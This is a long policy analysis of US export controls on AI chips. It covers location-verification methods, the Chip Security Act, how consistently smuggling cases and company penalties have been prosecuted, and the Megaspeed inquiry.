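A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is, although a fast one is strong evidence that it is near the server. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables do not run in straight lines, and the chip needs time to sign its answer. A chip that is in Malaysia, as declared, might therefore take 15 milliseconds to reply and fail the test. Putting a server closer to the chip solves this problem. Replies to several servers also narrow down the location, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

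A smuggler can delay a reply, for instance by sending it along a roundabout route, but that only makes the location less certain. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fibre-optic lines could also make replies arrive sooner than expected. This could fool a system that assumes normal internet speeds, but not one that calculates distance using the speed of light, as in the table. Taking over a landmark server or copying the chip's secret key would be more serious. With the key, an ordinary computer in Malaysia could send replies in place of a chip in Shanghai.

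*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found the method feasible and precise enough for export enforcement, though much less precise than GPS. Researchers have demonstrated it on Nvidia H100s, using servers rented from Google. The method is also cheap compared with the chips. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the institute estimates that the software update would cost less than $1 million and that 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for all of them.

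*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious, calling the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It still concludes that delay checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, are the most robust and practical way to verify location, and that the checks get cheaper relative to inspections as the number of chips grows.

CSET recommends that one organisation be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after a resale. It also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. If Nvidia ran them, it would again be checking its own customers.

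### What location checks miss

A chip can respond to a location check only when it is installed, switched on and connected to the network. These checks therefore reveal little about chips in transit or storage, and many of the known schemes depended on moving or storing servers. Company-1's servers allegedly went on to China after delivery without being installed, so they would never have responded to a landmark server in Southeast Asia.

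A rule could require every chip to report its location within, say, 60 days of delivery, so that a missing report would serve as a warning. But Megaspeed's stored servers would have missed the deadline whether they were in a Malaysian warehouse or already in China. Nvidia would have known which serial numbers to look for, and an inspector would still have had to find the chips.

The method would be more useful against the alleged DeepSeek scheme, in which dealers reportedly took servers apart after an inspection. If those chips had been responding to a landmark server every day, the responses would have stopped as soon as the dealers unplugged them. The seller could have asked questions that week rather than at the next audit.

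U.S. authorities have used a simpler method to follow chips in transit, hiding tracking devices in server shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025), which relays a Reuters report. A tracker can follow a crate through a warehouse, where a chip cannot respond to a location check. But agents have to suspect a shipment beforehand and get the device into it, so the method suits investigations better than routine checks on every buyer.

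Location checks also don't show who owns or uses a chip. A server in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company secretly owned it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the related objection that a chip's location means something only in context. These limits are a good reason to keep checking buyers, but location is still worth checking because most of the known cases involve chips that went to China.

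A chip also keeps working after it fails a location check, so a smuggler in China can block the messages and go on using it. The seller can refuse further orders and BIS can open a case, but the computing power is already in China.

### Asking the buyer to send a chip back

Avellar and Grunewald describe another way to check a buyer without visiting it. BIS would choose chips at random by serial number and order the owner to send them to a nearby U.S. embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would examine the chips and return them. A missing or late chip would lead to an investigation.

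The disruption should be small, because data centres already replace some chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. BIS could also lend the owner a spare chip.

BIS would first need a registry of who owns which chip, which it does not have. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a chip with another chip's serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

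Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests as highly effective, the same rating they give to on-site inspections and delay checks. CSET, which calls return requests mail-in inspections, ranks them below the other two methods. One weakness is that a flight from southern China to Malaysia takes about four hours, so a smuggler with a 48-hour deadline could have a courier bring a single chip back. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL, which helps only if the carrier collects the chip from the registered data centre. BIS could also ask for 50 chips at once, which would be much harder to pull out of working servers in China and carry through customs unnoticed.

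Even so, a return request, unlike the other methods, lets embassy staff check whether the chip works in a test machine without anyone from the buyer's company present. A buyer that had only replicas, as Company-1 allegedly did, would have had no real chip to send.

### Nvidia's tracking software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software can indicate which country a chip is in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia's location feature uses the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and that Blackwell chips will reportedly get it first.

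Customers choose whether to install the software, so a smuggler can leave it out. But an honest buyer, such as a new cloud company that raises several of BIS's red flags, could share its location data to show that its chips are where it said they would be. Nvidia and the server makers could also require the software in their sales contracts and treat a refusal as a red flag. They could then notice within days if a customer's servers disappeared.

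### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist, sponsored a matching bill in the House.

The Chip Security Act was still not law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, according to the record of votes in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, though some reports mistakenly say that Congress passed it that month. The vote came a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro indictment. Supporters then attached the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On December 9, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version of the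 defence bill included the act and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that anyone exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. The original bill allowed 180 days. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has diverted the chip, as far as practicable and with techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. Judging by the committee's text and the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft, any of these could qualify:

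- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic certification by an American company that it still has secure control of its chips
- delay checks using a landmark server
- another mechanism that the Commerce Department accepts

The bill could therefore become law without requiring any chip to respond to a landmark server. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, reads the text as leaving the choice of method to the Commerce Department. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, companies would choose a method and the department could demand a second one. If Commerce accepted periodic audits, the old problems of replicas and advance notice would return, since, as Rehman points out, "periodic" does not mean random.

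Supporters say delay checks would give BIS leads it cannot get by visiting a couple of thousand buyers a year. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan also called on the government to explore location verification. The industry has raised several objections, some much stronger than others.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, wrote in March 2026 that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", although they never put it in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. "Infeasible" is hard to defend, since there is a working demonstration on H100s and Nvidia is building its own version. "Untested" is fairer, because nobody has run such a system on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners want to defeat it. CSET proposes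 letting companies try different methods at first and having BIS decide later whether to require a particular one.

Dunlap objects that the system would produce many false alarms, each of which BIS would have to investigate. At the replacement rate in the supercomputing study, the owners of a million chips would replace about 4,500 a year, or 12 a day, and each replaced chip would stop responding. But broken chips fail a few at a time in many places, while a smuggler tends to remove hundreds from one site. BIS could therefore ignore scattered failures and investigate large groups, though it would miss small smugglers. Network faults could still stop all the chips in a data centre from responding at once, so BIS would need agents to follow up, and Dunlap's former colleagues already have long lists of cases.

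Nvidia's main worry is that foreign customers will not trust chips that report their location. In the summer of 2025, Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and the company replied that they contained no kill switches or backdoors. The bill does not require a kill switch. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause under which the bill cannot be read to require mechanisms that may "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. Delay checks also do not reveal the data a chip is processing.

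A buyer in Malaysia or the Gulf might still wonder what a later software update could do. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) says the bill would create an "attack surface", a new way in for hackers, and criticises its inclusion in the defence bill for limiting debate. Such fears could push some customers towards Huawei, though Transformer judged Huawei's chips far behind American ones in quality and supply. Nobody knows how many customers would switch, so this objection is harder to dismiss than the claim that the technology cannot work.

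The bill covers exported chips, but Hao Global and others bought theirs inside the United States and smuggled them out. If manufacturers installed the location software only on declared exports, chips smuggled this way would not have it. Installing it on every chip would close this gap, but American data centres would then have to accept the same tracking as foreign ones, or at least have the software on their machines.

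## How similar cases have been punished

Prosecution is inconsistent when authorities treat similar cases differently without a legally recognised reason. Cases are similar if the defendants did much the same thing, knew much the same facts and caused similar harm. Inconsistent prosecution is a broader idea than the legal defence of selective prosecution, which requires a defendant to show that prosecutors chose them on improper grounds such as race or religion.

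Most differences between cases have ordinary reasons. Prosecutors may have a suspect's text messages in one case and only shipping records in another. A defendant who pleads guilty and helps investigators can expect a lighter sentence, and one who lives in China may never face trial. Prosecutors rarely say publicly why they didn't charge someone, so an unexplained difference may still have a good reason.

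### The criminal cases so far

The table covers the publicly known U.S. criminal cases over AI chips since 2023. Each time listed runs from the alleged start of the conduct to the first arrest or charge. Unless a row includes a guilty plea, its contents are allegations.

| Case | Value | Main charges | Time to charge | Status | Supplier charged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | Tens of millions of dollars | Export violation | 34 months (from October 2022) | Two people charged August 2025 | No |
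| Hsu and Hao Global, Houston | At least $160 million | Smuggling, unlawful export activities | 7 months (from October 2024) | Both pleaded guilty October 2025; Hsu's sentencing date was February 18, 2026 | No |
| Gong, Houston | Same network | Conspiracy, smuggling | 25 months (from November 2023) | Pleaded not guilty | No |
| Yuan, Houston | Same network | Conspiracy to violate export controls | 6 months (from May 2025) | Pleaded not guilty | No |
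| Janford Realtor, Tampa | $3.89 million received from China | Export violations, smuggling, money laundering | 26 months (from September 2023) | Four people charged; one guilty plea reported December 2026 | Yes, Raymond |
| Zheng, Kelly and English, Atlanta | $170 million order, never filled | Conspiracy to smuggle and violate export controls | 34 months (from May 2023) | Charged March 2026 | No |
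| Super Micro, New York | $2.5 billion in sales, at least $510 million of it sent to China | Conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggle and defraud the United States | 29 months (from October 2023) | Sun pleaded guilty October 2026; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang is a fugitive; Shao charged December 2026 | Company insiders, not the company |
| Earthmade, Los Angeles | Over $300 million | Conspiracy to violate export controls, two other counts | At least 33 months (from 2023) | Lui arrested October 2026 | No |

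These cases involve 17 people. *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China* (Dennis, 2026) counts eleven defendants since November 2025, but it omits Zheng, Kelly and English and predates the charges against Shao.

Three of the 17 have pleaded guilty, and so has Hao Global, the only company charged. Nicholas Ganjei, the U.S. attorney in southern Texas, called Hsu's conviction the first in an AI diversion case, according to KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster. Hsu entered his plea three years after the chip controls began.

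Sun's plea was the first in the Super Micro case. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that he admitted four counts covering export violations, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstruction of justice. Liaw's trial was due to start in November 2026, but Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reports that it was delayed until March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro for material that might help Liaw's defence.

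How long prosecutors take to bring charges has little to do with the size of the scheme. Hsu was arrested quickly because agents were following the chips while he was still shipping them. They stopped one of his shipments in Atlanta in February 2025, according to The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy. In early May someone told agents about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse, and BIS sent in an undercover agent two days later. Agents then removed the chips, and the smugglers, who thought thieves had taken them, paid a $1 million ransom into a government-controlled account.

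Investigators rarely get evidence like that. Lui's alleged exports ran from 2023 to 2024 (CNA, *US arrests man over alleged smuggling*, 2026), so much of the evidence would have been old by the time of the arrest. The Super Micro figure in the table also depends on when the scheme is taken to have started. Freifeld, in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), puts the start at around 2024 rather than October 2023.

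The Zheng case is more puzzling because prosecutors did not file charges until March 2026, though BIS had received screenshots of English's correspondence in early 2024. The supplier had refused the order, so there were no chips to recover, and agents with dozens of other cases may have had more urgent work.

### Charges and possible sentences

Ho, one of Janford's two owners, faced 18 counts in the original indictment, 15 of which carried up to 20 years each, according to the Department of Justice. Covering Katy News reports that Hsu faced at most 15 years in total, ten for smuggling and five for the export violations. Yet Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million from China, about 13 times what the Janford defendants allegedly received.

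Hsu's guilty plea probably explains much of this gap, because a plea agreement usually covers less than an indictment, which sets out everything prosecutors hope to prove. Hsu also agreed to cooperate. Within the Janford case, the number of counts seems to reflect each defendant's alleged role. Raymond, the supplier, faced 12 counts, and Li and Chen faced four each.

Bail decisions have also varied. After the Janford arrests, Ho and Chen went into custody while Raymond was released on bond, according to ArcaMax. Judges decide bail largely based on whether a defendant is likely to flee, so these differences are weak evidence of how prosecutors choose their cases.

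The main published accounts of Hsu's case do not report a sentence, so the closest comparisons are with people sentenced over other technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's annual report lists several for fiscal 2025. Lin Chen got four months in prison and a $5,000 fine over chipmaking equipment for a Chinese company on the Entity List. Richard Shih got five years' probation over software and analytic equipment for listed Chinese organisations, and David Bohmerwald got two years' probation over accelerometers sent to Hong Kong.

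Judges gave longer sentences in the Russian cases. Of nine people sentenced over aircraft parts, electronics or machine tools for Russia, seven went to prison, for 15 to 70 months. The comparison is rough because the schemes differed in size and some defendants may have cooperated. Shih forfeited $85,000 and Bohmerwald $10,000, far less than Hsu's $160 million, so a judge would have good reason to treat Hsu more severely.

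### Which suppliers face charges

Prosecutors charged Raymond because he allegedly knew that the chips he supplied were going to China. They have not charged Lenovo, which sold Hsu his chips. Hsu admitted telling Lenovo's compliance staff that the first batch was for an American user. Lenovo told The Wire China that its customer had "falsified their identity, paperwork, and compliance assurances".

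Lenovo may still have been careless. Ganjei said that Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources", yet it agreed to buy about $160 million worth of chips. Grunewald told The Wire China that the question for a company like Lenovo was whether it should have done better due diligence. Deliveries from Lenovo seem to have continued after agents stopped the shipment in Atlanta. If Lenovo knew about the stop, that was a very serious red flag. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

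Carelessness is not enough for a criminal conviction. It may not be enough for a civil penalty against Lenovo either, because Lenovo describes its sale as domestic and Hao Global did the exporting. There is therefore a clear legal reason to treat Raymond and Lenovo differently, if the allegations against Raymond are true. The supplier in the Zheng case has an even stronger defense, since it questioned the order and never filled it.

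### Freight companies

None of the defendants is a freight company, although every completed scheme needed someone to move the hardware. In Hsu's first shipment, an international courier collected the chips from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong. The export papers misdescribed the goods, so the courier may not have known what it was carrying.

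Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, allegedly did much more. According to court documents cited by The Wire China, it was the buyer behind Hsu's second order and wired Hao Global $1.5 million for the deposit. Someone affiliated with it also offered the ransom to the undercover agent. Other messages and filings link Fortune Global to Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen.

Arresting anyone at Fortune Global would be difficult while they stay in Hong Kong or mainland China, but BIS can issue a temporary denial order without an arrest. In February 2025 it issued one against Apelsin Logistics, a Turkish transport company and several others that had allegedly helped send American goods to Russia. It also renewed orders against Russian airlines throughout the fiscal year.

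BIS's list for fiscal 2025 contains no denial order over AI chips. Secrecy could explain this, because the Houston case did not become public until December 2025. But secrecy was no longer a reason in 2026, and BIS still added nobody to the Entity List in the first half of that year. It is also hard to explain by the evidence alone why logistics companies that supply Russia are treated differently from those that supply China, since prosecutors had already described Fortune Global's role in court.

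### What companies have paid

The largest penalties have gone to companies that supplied China with chipmaking tools, design software or sensors. None of the settlements in the table concerned AI chips.

| Company | Goods | Value of goods | BIS penalty | Penalty as share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | Chipmaking equipment for China | $126 million | $252 million | 200% |
| Cadence | Chip-design software and hardware for China | $45.3 million | $95.3 million | 210% |
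| Bosch | Sensors and software for China | — | About $36 million | — |
| Exyte | Chip-factory parts for China | $2.8 million | $1.5 million | 54% |
| GlobalFoundries | Silicon wafers for China | $17.1 million | $500,000 | 3% |
| Integra Technologies | Transistors for Russia | $6.7 million | $3.3 million | 49% |
| Haas Automation | Machine parts for Russia and China | $29,254 | $1.5 million | 5,100% |

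BIS can charge up to $374,474 per violation, however little the goods are worth. Haas had 42 violations, so it could have been fined more than $15 million for parts worth less than a new car. A company that makes many small illegal sales can therefore owe far more, relative to the value of the goods, than one that makes a single large sale.

Cadence is the only company in the table that pleaded guilty to a crime. Applied Materials sold more to China and paid a larger civil penalty, but BIS accepted that the company had misunderstood the law. According to Kharon, which researches sanctions and trade risks, BIS told Applied Materials in September 2020 that it needed a licence to sell certain equipment to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The company worried that waiting for one could put $1 billion a year in business at risk, so it moved the final assembly to South Korea. It believed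 this made the equipment foreign and therefore not subject to the U.S. rules.

A prosecutor might think Applied Materials' belief was self-serving, but would have to prove that the company knew it was breaking the law. Cadence was in a worse position because 57 of its 61 civil violations involved acting with knowledge or reason to know.

BIS still gave Applied Materials the maximum penalty. Fisher-Owens, an export-control lawyer whom Kharon interviewed, saw no real mitigation in the case and thought the company's size also mattered. He suggested that BIS believes "big companies are not going to pay much attention to small penalties". This is a defensible reason to fine a large company more, though it means two companies could pay different amounts for the same conduct.

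Bosch avoided prosecution by reporting itself and cooperating. It also added 66 compliance employees, according to the trade consultant Michael Ford. Bosch had done more than misread a complicated rule, since it had also failed to properly investigate warnings from third parties. But its treatment is a poor example of inconsistency because it fits the government's stated policy of rewarding companies that come forward.

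### When reporting a violation leads to a fine

A company makes a voluntary self-disclosure when it reports its own violation to the government, usually hoping for a lighter penalty. BIS gives this "great weight" as a mitigating factor, according to the law firm Troutman. Under a 2024 rule, when a violation is smaller and has few aggravating factors, BIS prefers to get the company to improve its compliance rather than fine it. Nearly all disclosures have ended with no action or a warning letter.

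Exyte, a German company that builds chip factories, was an exception. Its Chinese subsidiary was involved in 13 transfers of flowmeters, pressure transmitters and similar parts to SMIC. These goods are in the EAR99 category, which usually needs no licence unless the buyer, use or destination is restricted. Exyte investigated the transfers, reported them and hired outside lawyers, but BIS still imposed a $1.5 million penalty. Troutman calls the case unusual and asks whether BIS is moving away from its more lenient policies.

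The answer affects whether a company should report. Exyte's maximum penalty was at least $5.6 million, twice the value of the goods. Suppose a similar company is certain to pay $1.5 million if it reports, and $5.6 million if it stays silent and BIS finds out. Staying silent would cost less on average if the chance of detection were below 27 percent (1.5 ÷ 5.6).

But most companies that report pay nothing. If only one disclosure in ten led to a $1.5 million penalty, reporting would cost $150,000 on average, and silence would be cheaper only if the chance of detection were below about 3 percent. These probabilities are invented, and the calculation leaves out legal fees and the risk that concealment leads to prosecution. But it shows that a few cases like Exyte's need not ruin the incentive to report, as long as companies continue to believe that such cases are rare.

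In fiscal 2025 BIS issued 455 warning letters but imposed civil penalties in only ten export cases. Its annual report does not name the recipients of the letters, so outsiders cannot easily check whether another company made the same mistake as Exyte and received only a letter. Comparing published settlements leaves out these most lenient outcomes and may therefore understate how much treatment varies.

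### Is enforcement much stronger?

BIS says it greatly increased enforcement in 2025. It reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties, up from $16 million in 2024, and 162 indictments, up from 112. These totals cover every kind of case BIS investigates, not just chips.

BIS names individual cases only by fiscal year. The table therefore uses the year to September 2025, which overlaps with most of calendar 2025.

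| Fiscal 2025 | Total | Largest case | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | $108.1 million | Cadence, $95.3 million | $12.8 million |
| Criminal fines | $84.0 million | Cadence, $78.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Forfeitures | $81.5 million | John Walker, $70.2 million | $11.3 million |

Cadence accounts for 88 percent of the civil penalties. The other nine companies' penalties totaled $12.8 million, not much more than the $10 million that BIS imposed on all companies in calendar year 2024. BIS suspended half of Cadence's civil penalty until the company paid its criminal penalty.

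Walker's case is an odd one to count as export enforcement because none of the listed charges was an export offence. It concerned helicopter parts sent to the Philippines, but the convictions were for aircraft fraud, employing mechanics and pilots without certificates, wire fraud and money laundering.

Without Cadence and Walker, the calendar 2025 total would be about $80 million. That is still five times the 2024 figure, even though the latter includes that year's largest cases. BIS's claim of stronger enforcement is therefore correct, but those two cases account for most of the roughly twentyfold increase.

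Large settlements still account for most of the total penalty amount. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology for China in the 12 months to May 2026. Applied Materials' $252 million and Cadence's combined $140 million make up about 93 percent of that.

The 45 percent rise in indictments is better evidence of a broader effort, because one big case cannot distort the count as much. But it is still weak evidence about AI chips, because the nine people and one company charged in the AI chip cases in 2025 would be about 6 percent of the 162 indictments if BIS counted all of them.

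Convictions lag further behind. BIS counts 65 people and companies convicted in fiscal 2025 and names 63 of them. None of those 63 cases concerned AI chips, though Cadence's and Lin Chen's came closest. Twenty-eight concerned firearms, ammunition or gun parts. Courts sealed the cases of the two unnamed defendants, but neither involved AI chips if Ganjei was right that Hsu's conviction was the first for AI diversion.

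The timing makes this record look slightly worse than it is. Hsu pleaded guilty ten days after the fiscal year ended, and BIS lists convictions by sentencing date, so Sun's will not appear until a judge sentences him. Even so, BIS's 2025 figures do not show that people who smuggle AI chips usually go to prison.

### Which differences remain unexplained?

Among the company settlements, the penalties for Exyte and GlobalFoundries are the hardest to reconcile. Both companies reported their own violations, and both cases involved loosely controlled goods for a Chinese chip company on the Entity List. GlobalFoundries supplied six times as much by value but paid a third as much, so its penalty was about one-eighteenth of Exyte's relative to the value of the goods.

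BIS blamed Exyte's inadequate compliance controls and noted that its subsidiary knew SMIC was the end user. These are legitimate reasons for a higher penalty, but they don't seem enough to explain the whole gap. The change of administration between the two settlements may explain more of it. A new administration can lawfully take a harder line, but that makes it hard for a company deciding whether to report a violation to predict the result.

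The charges against Gong and Yuan also look uneven. Gong allegedly ran the operation that put false labels on Nvidia chips and prepared them for export. The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) accuses him of conspiracy and smuggling, and he faced up to ten years in prison. Yuan faced up to 20 years for allegedly conspiring to violate export controls, although his known role was smaller. He organised people to inspect the chips and helped arrange storage for another shipment.

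The evidence may explain this. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Yuan agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention China and discussed giving the authorities false information about the customer. These conversations could help prove that he knew the exports were illegal. The charges were also only the initial ones, which prosecutors can change before trial.

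Less is known about a Massachusetts vendor that, according to The Wire China, twice sent pallets of Nvidia chips to the New Jersey warehouse. Unlike Fortune Global, it is a company American prosecutors could easily pursue. It may have believed a false story, as Lenovo says it did, or it may be helping the investigation. There is no public explanation for why prosecutors have charged other suppliers and middlemen but not this vendor.

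Super Micro could become the most important comparison. Cadence pleaded guilty over a conspiracy involving its employees in China. At Super Micro, a co-founder who sat on the board allegedly took part, and the company received the revenue from $2.5 billion in sales. U.S. law can hold a company criminally responsible for what employees do as part of their jobs and partly for its benefit. If the allegations are true, Super Micro's position would in some ways be worse than Cadence's.

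Super Micro says that the conspirators deceived it, and its compliance staff did put holds on suspicious orders. Prosecutors could decide not to charge the company for those reasons, but they have not announced a decision, and the grand jury subpoena suggests that they are still gathering evidence. It is too early to say that Super Micro and Cadence have been treated inconsistently. Liaw's trial in March 2027 may reveal how much others at the company knew.

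## When policy and politics affect enforcement

Some differences between cases could come from decisions by senior officials rather than by investigators and prosecutors. Officials can change what is banned, as BIS did in January 2026 when it dropped the presumption of denial for the H200. They can change priorities, for example by moving agents from firearms cases to chip cases. They can also stop or steer a particular case for reasons unrelated to the evidence, the law or general policy, such as doing a company a favour.

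An elected government is entitled to change the rules and set priorities, even unwisely, whereas interference is improper in itself. Any of these can change the chance that a smuggler is punished, so the distinction may not matter to smugglers.

Enforcement priorities and interference can look the same from outside. A department that tells its agents to go slowly on every China case during trade talks is setting a priority, but it is interfering if it gives the same instruction to protect one company. A senior official who asks about a case isn't necessarily interfering, since supervising cases is part of the job. Whether the official interfered depends on why they stepped in and whether the case changed as a result.

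### The Megaspeed inquiry by date

The government's handling of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is the most detailed public test of how policy and politics affect enforcement. Nvidia has been in contact with officials about the company.

The official account is the Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Other dates come from unnamed officials who spoke to The New York Times. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) collects their claims and the official replies.

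| Date | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an inquiry into Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| Late 2024 | U.S. authorities ask Nvidia for records related to Megaspeed | Nvidia's general counsel |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed; U.S. agents and Singapore officers visit the company and interview Alice Huang, then its chief executive | Joint statement |
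| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel emails the investigators | Unnamed officials |
| September 2025 | Singapore asks the United States for help | Singapore's government |
| Later in 2025 | Commerce pauses its work and the case moves to the Justice Department | Unnamed officials; the joint statement confirms that Justice took the lead, but gives no date |
| November 17, 2026 | The Justice Department posts the joint statement | Justice Department |
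| November 23, 2026 | BIS moves to add Megaspeed to the Entity List | BIS |
| December 8, 2026 | Prosecutors charge Shao with diverting servers, partly on Megaspeed's behalf | Superseding indictment |

The late-2024 U.S. request for records on Megaspeed became public only in December 2026, when EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reported what Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had told lawmakers. Nvidia has said it never received a formal warning about Megaspeed. The request did not order Nvidia to stop selling to Megaspeed, but it gave Nvidia a reason to look closely at the company roughly half a year before Nvidia stopped supplying it.

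### Nvidia's email to the investigators

The email from Nvidia alarmed the export-control agents because Teter wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS and their superior, had given the company permission to contact them. Agents often talk to companies about cases that involve them, so the contact itself was not unusual. But some of the agents thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia violated government procedure and might taint the case, according to the New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026).

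The agents declined to meet Nvidia and forwarded the emails. Within hours, Kessler reportedly told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". A Commerce Department spokesperson later used the same phrase to defend the whole department and said it had been "aggressively enforcing its rules".

If this account is right, Nvidia did not get its meeting and Kessler did not tell anyone to drop the case. But he gave the instruction after the agents had reported the emails, so it is weak evidence of what he intended earlier. Nobody has said publicly what he and Nvidia discussed. He may have tried to help the company, or he may only have told its lawyers to take their questions to the people running the case.

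People who spoke to The New York Times said officials moved the inquiry to the Justice Department to protect it, because Kessler had exposed himself to accusations of undue influence. If so, the email affected who ran the inquiry but hardly helped Megaspeed, since the Justice Department can bring criminal charges and BIS cannot. The newspaper's headline, that the inquiry "was halted after Nvidia intervention", could suggest instead that Nvidia got what it wanted.

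The joint statement says it addresses inaccurate reporting but does not identify the errors. It says the Justice Department took the lead after the June 2025 visit, and it does not mention the August email. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request. The joint statement is consistent with that report, because Commerce could pause while the Justice Department continued.

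Democrats in Congress are investigating whether Nvidia's contacts influenced the inquiry, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026). Kessler's messages from the summer of 2025 would probably be better evidence on this question than further testimony from memory. On the public evidence, Nvidia's use of his name was a serious mistake by someone, but there is little sign that it weakened the criminal case.

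### Should the criminal inquiry go first?

BIS has good reasons to step back when prosecutors take over, because a parallel civil inquiry can damage the criminal case. Civil subpoenas and interviews give suspects an idea of what investigators know, and the suspects may then delete messages or leave the country. If two teams question the same witness, a defence lawyer can use any differences between the two statements. In the Houston case, agents went undercover and secretly removed chips from a warehouse, which they could not have done if BIS had already acted publicly against the smugglers.

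Megaspeed may also have interested counterintelligence officers, who sometimes prefer watching a suspect to disrupting one. Oreskovic cites a New York Times report that several Megaspeed executives had direct contact with a Chinese spy agency. Counterintelligence interest could explain some of the secrecy, but the reported contacts are also a reason to cut off the company's chip supply sooner.

The criminal inquiry led to an indictment in December 2026. Oreskovic writes that this appears to be the first time U.S. law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling. But the U.S. Department of Justice named Megaspeed without charging it. Scribner (2026) reports in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* that Shao, the new defendant, is a fugitive, as is Chang. Shao faces up to 30 years in prison if the United States can arrest him.

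Secrecy is a weaker argument here than in Houston. Megaspeed had known about the investigation since June 2025, when American agents came to its premises and questioned its chief executive. She left the company at the end of August.

BIS can also tell a seller, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Such letters to Nvidia and the main server makers could have blocked orders in Megaspeed's name without a public announcement. According to Gioino, Nvidia says Megaspeed was not the subject of such a letter. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, has asked Commerce for a list of every such letter since January 2025, which should show whether BIS warned anyone else.

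Singapore ran its own investigation and says it received "limited information or assistance" after asking for help in September 2025. U.S. grand jury secrecy rules may partly explain this, and requests between governments are often slow. Singapore's police eventually found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

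American sellers' records might have helped the police establish who told the suppliers what, but no public evidence suggests the records would have changed the result. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six people, and the U.S. and Singaporean governments have agreed to keep discussing the case.

### Why BIS took so long to list Megaspeed

For most of November 2026, politicians argued about why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List. On November 23, BIS filed a rule that added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Four of the seven have Megaspeed in their names or are known to be its subsidiaries. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that sellers now need a licence to send the companies anything covered by the EAR, and that BIS will normally refuse to grant one. The rule also lists 7Road International,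 Megaspeed's former name, as an alias.

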